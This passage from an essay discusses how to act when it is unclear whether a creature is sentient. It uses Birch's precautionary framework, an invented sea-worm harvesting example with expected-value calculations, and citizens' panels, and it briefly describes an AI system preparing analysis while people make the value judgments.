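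The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, but results can vary widely around it. Stephenson (2025) derives both the expected value and the variance of the total loss for such forecasts. In the example, a screener that catches each of the 10 findings with probability 0.9 has about a 35% chance of missing none and a 26% chance of missing two or more. Someone particularly worried about a bad year might therefore pay for more reviews than the rule recommends.

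### A low bar for review and a higher one for action

A review doesn't commit anyone to changing anything, so weak evidence can be enough to start one. Banning a practice has drawbacks, so it should require stronger evidence. Birch likewise thinks weak evidence should be enough to start a discussion about precautions but not to justify drastic ones.

He also thinks that denying feelings to a creature that has them tends to do more harm than attributing them to one that does not. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that an appeal to caution does not settle which error to avoid. Someone mainly worried about pain in fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence, while someone mainly worried about the people who catch and eat fish will wait for strong evidence, and both are being cautious. They add that liberty could be the default,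 with the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* argues that attributing moral status to too many beings may be riskier than attributing it to too few. Żuradzki, in a commentary on Birch's book, asks for the priority to be justified with more attention to differences between domains.

That request seems right, because the downsides differ between domains. Giving pain relief to an unresponsive patient has few downsides, whereas closing a fishery can ruin a town.

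Sebo (2024) argues in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* that any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering morally should get at least some consideration in decisions that affect it. By the weather rule, this threshold would suit someone who thinks ignoring a being that matters is 1,000 times worse than considering one that doesn't.

### A worm with disputed signs of pain

After reviewers flag a finding, they need a policy for cases where its kind is still unclear. Suppose a company harvests a newly discovered sea worm and heats it alive to extract a useful chemical. Biologists then report that the worm guards injured segments and tolerates stronger shocks before leaving a burrow it prefers. But its nerves form a loose net, with one small cluster that may combine information as a brain does. The biologists put the probability that the worm feels pain at 0.05.

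The company could chill the worms first, which would prevent any pain with probability 0.8 and cost 6 per worm. On the same scale, heating a worm that feels pain does a harm of 100. (The worm and the numbers are invented.)

One policy is to treat the worm like the known case it most resembles. The worm's nerves are most like a jellyfish's, so nothing changes if the company compares nerves, but the worm's behaviour is most like a hermit crab's. The policy gives a quick answer, though whoever picks the features to compare determines that answer, perhaps without noticing.

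Biologists can instead rely on how closely species are related. Birch (2020), in *Zones of precaution*, proposes protecting a whole order of animals, such as the decapods, on evidence from a single species, so that nobody has to test thousands of species one by one. This rule would not help the worm if nobody had tested any of its relatives, but if the evidence about the worm were good enough, it would protect the worm's entire order.

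A second policy is to form several extensions of the concept and ask people to choose between them, as the CoinRun agent did with its two candidate goals. "Pain" might cover any state that makes an animal guard an injury and give something up to avoid another injury, or it might cover only unpleasant feelings. The worm is in pain on the first reading, but nobody knows whether it is on the second. People can choose the reading that captures what they care about, but their choice doesn't settle whether a worm has feelings.

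They can also choose only from the options on the list. Experts drew up the shortlists for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' panel on climate policy. Birch found no sign that members could consider the Green Party's plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 a tonne by 2030. Some options were also too vague. Almost all members (99%) supported forests and better forest management, but the parties' plans at the time ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year, and the vote did not show which plan members preferred. Birch recommends publishing the options in advance and letting affected groups add feasible ones.

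The third policy is to preserve the concept's function. Under this policy, "pain" applies to the worm only if the worm feels something. This rules out the purely behavioural reading but does not resolve the company's uncertainty. The policy worked better in the *Causby* case, because judges could tell what landowners used the air for.

A new word may not help either. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that philosophers often overstate what newly designed concepts can do. In her view, a concept such as "brain death" can guide people again only if it addresses the moral considerations behind the concept it replaces. The company could call the worm's state "damage response", but it would still have to decide whether to chill the worms.

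### Precaution while the question is open

Birch designed the fourth policy for cases in which experts disagree about sentience and may keep disagreeing for a long time. He calls a creature a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A creature is an "investigation priority" if the evidence falls short but more research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects the creature in ways that might call for precautions.

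Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates, and spiders and insect larvae as investigation priorities. He also counts penaeid shrimps as investigation priorities, although the 2021 review he led recommended legal protection for all decapods. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that some investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied.

If experts classed the worm as only an investigation priority, the company's first duty would be to help find out more. If they classed it as a sentience candidate, the company would be reckless or negligent to keep heating worms without considering precautions. This would be true even though the probability of sentience was only 0.05, since Birch does not require sentience to be likely.

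He suggests four tests for whether a precaution is proportionate:

1. **Permissible in principle.** Chilling worms violates nobody's rights and is unlikely to offend anyone's basic values.
2. **Adequate.** The precaution must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if none can, reduce it as far as any permissible option does. Chilling fails one time in five, and people would have to decide whether that is acceptable.
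3. **Reasonably necessary.** If chilling is adequate, a ban on harvesting would impose costs that go beyond what is needed.
4. **Consistent.** If the law requires cooks to stun crabs, there should be a reason in the evidence for treating worms differently.

Chilling would probably pass, though a panel that found a one-in-five failure rate unacceptable might prefer a ban. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, note that almost everyone agrees we should not take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but that the practical implications depend on what counts as excessive. Birch's tests specify what people should discuss but let them decide the answer, which makes the policy easier to accept but harder to predict.

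### Weighing the answers by probability

The fifth policy is to multiply probability by moral value. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for cases of uncertain sentience. One permits us to treat the being as non-sentient, another requires us to treat it as sentient, and the third requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. He finds the first less plausible than the other two.

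Chilling the worm prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 × 0.8, or 4, but costs 6, so the company should not do it unless the probability rises from 0.05 to above 6/80, or 0.075. A biologist who put the probability at 0.1 would recommend chilling, and nobody could easily show that 0.05 was the better estimate.

Weighing by probability still gives the company a reason to investigate whether the worm feels pain. Suppose a study could settle the question for certain. With probability 0.05, the company would learn that the worm does feel pain and start chilling, for a net gain of 74 per worm (80 in harm prevented, minus the cost of 6). The study is therefore worth 0.05 × 74, or 3.7, for every worm the company would otherwise heat, so for a harvest of a million worms it would be worth paying up to 3.7 million.

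Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, sees no conflict between precaution and this kind of calculation, because measures with a high ratio of benefit to cost deserve more caution. Birch is more doubtful. There are no agreed probabilities for such cases, and no agreed scale for comparing a worm's suffering with a company's costs. The calculation depended heavily on the figure of 100 for the worm's pain, and there was no evidence for that figure.

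Small weights can also add up to enormous totals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine that each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Together, the insects would count as much as 10 trillion people, over 1,000 times the human population. Some readers will conclude that insects should take priority over humans, and others that something is wrong with the method of adding up weights.

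| Policy | What the company should do with the worms |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Carry on, if it compares nerves; protect them, if it compares behaviour |
| Several extensions | Ask people what they mean by "pain", and act on the answer if it settles the case |
| Function | Find out whether worms feel anything; no instruction until then |
| Proportionate precaution | Probably chill them, if experts call them candidates; otherwise investigate |
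| Probability | Not chill them at 0.05, but pay for a study |

The policies disagree most about what to do before the evidence improves. A sensible combination would use the second and third policies to work out what people care about, then choose either the fourth or the fifth to follow until the evidence improves. Similarity is best used only to suggest which cases to look at, because people who use it to decide a case may not notice that they had a choice.

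### Who should choose?

Birch thinks scientists should judge whether a creature is a sentience candidate, and members of the public should judge which precautions are proportionate. He worries about what he calls the tyranny of expert values. In March 2020, British scientific advisers recommended closing schools to keep intensive care units from filling up. They had weighed harm to children against harm to people at risk from the virus, but they presented their conclusion as what the evidence supported. Birch objects that a few experts made this trade-off for everyone, though he does not say they made it wrongly. He thinks leaving it to professional ethicists would have the same fault.

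Birch proposes panels of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens, who would deliberate in groups of 10 to 25 and could add members to speak for those who cannot attend, including animals. The panels would advise elected politicians, who would still make the law. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel would have to defer to its conclusions without having heard the reasons for them. Birch replies that this is a serious problem for something as radical as compulsory veganism, but much less serious for choosing between precautions when most people already accept that some are needed. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are concerned instead that panels of humans are unlikely to act boldly against human interests.

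Panels also take a lot of time. Birch's procedure lasts about six days, so 150 people would spend a total of 900 days on it. The earlier calculation treated a miss as being as bad as 200 reviews. If each review took a day, a panel would take more time than that and would never be worth holding. But for a practice that might hurt millions of animals, a miss could easily be as bad as 100,000 reviews, and the threshold for holding a panel would then be 0.9%. One reader could check every flag, leaving a panel to discuss only the few cases with the most at stake. For smaller decisions, Birch suggests that a chef or the head of a technology company should at least ask whether they could justify their choice to such a panel.

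An AI system could do much of the preparation. It could detect that the worm is unlike earlier cases, list possible extensions of "pain", find the evidence that each depends on, and work out what each policy implies. People should choose the extension and set the weights that determine the threshold, which are value judgments even though they look technical. A system that gave a miss a weight of 20 instead of 200 would have a threshold of 5%. It would discard a finding with a 2% chance of being application-changing, even if its probabilities were accurate.

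Sometimes the system will have to act before anyone answers. It should then prefer the action that people can most easily reverse, such as keeping the worms in a tank instead of heating them. Even that choice isn't neutral, because if the worms can suffer, they might suffer in the tank.

### What if people have no settled view?

Asking people works only if they have an answer, and they may not have one for a new kind of case. Anaesthetists found this when they consulted the Pope in 1957.

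People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the concept. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking whether something is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. Experts who disagree about whether the worm feels pain might all accept that the evidence makes it a candidate, and the company could start chilling worms on that basis.

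People can also form a view while they discuss a case. Birch answered questions from public panels on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. He had worried that panel members would just repeat what experts told them, but he found that they deferred to the experts on the science and often disagreed with them about values. He is drawn to the philosopher Bernard Williams's suggestion that ethical discussion aims at confidence in shared values, rather than at discovering facts or merely making a decision.

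This answers only part of the objection, because a view people form during a discussion may depend on how the organisers presented the case. The organisers could test this by giving two panels the same evidence but different lists of options, or the same options in a different order. If both panels reached the same answer, it would probably reflect what the members cared about. If they did not, the organisers should report the disagreement, treat any decision as temporary, and set a date to review it.
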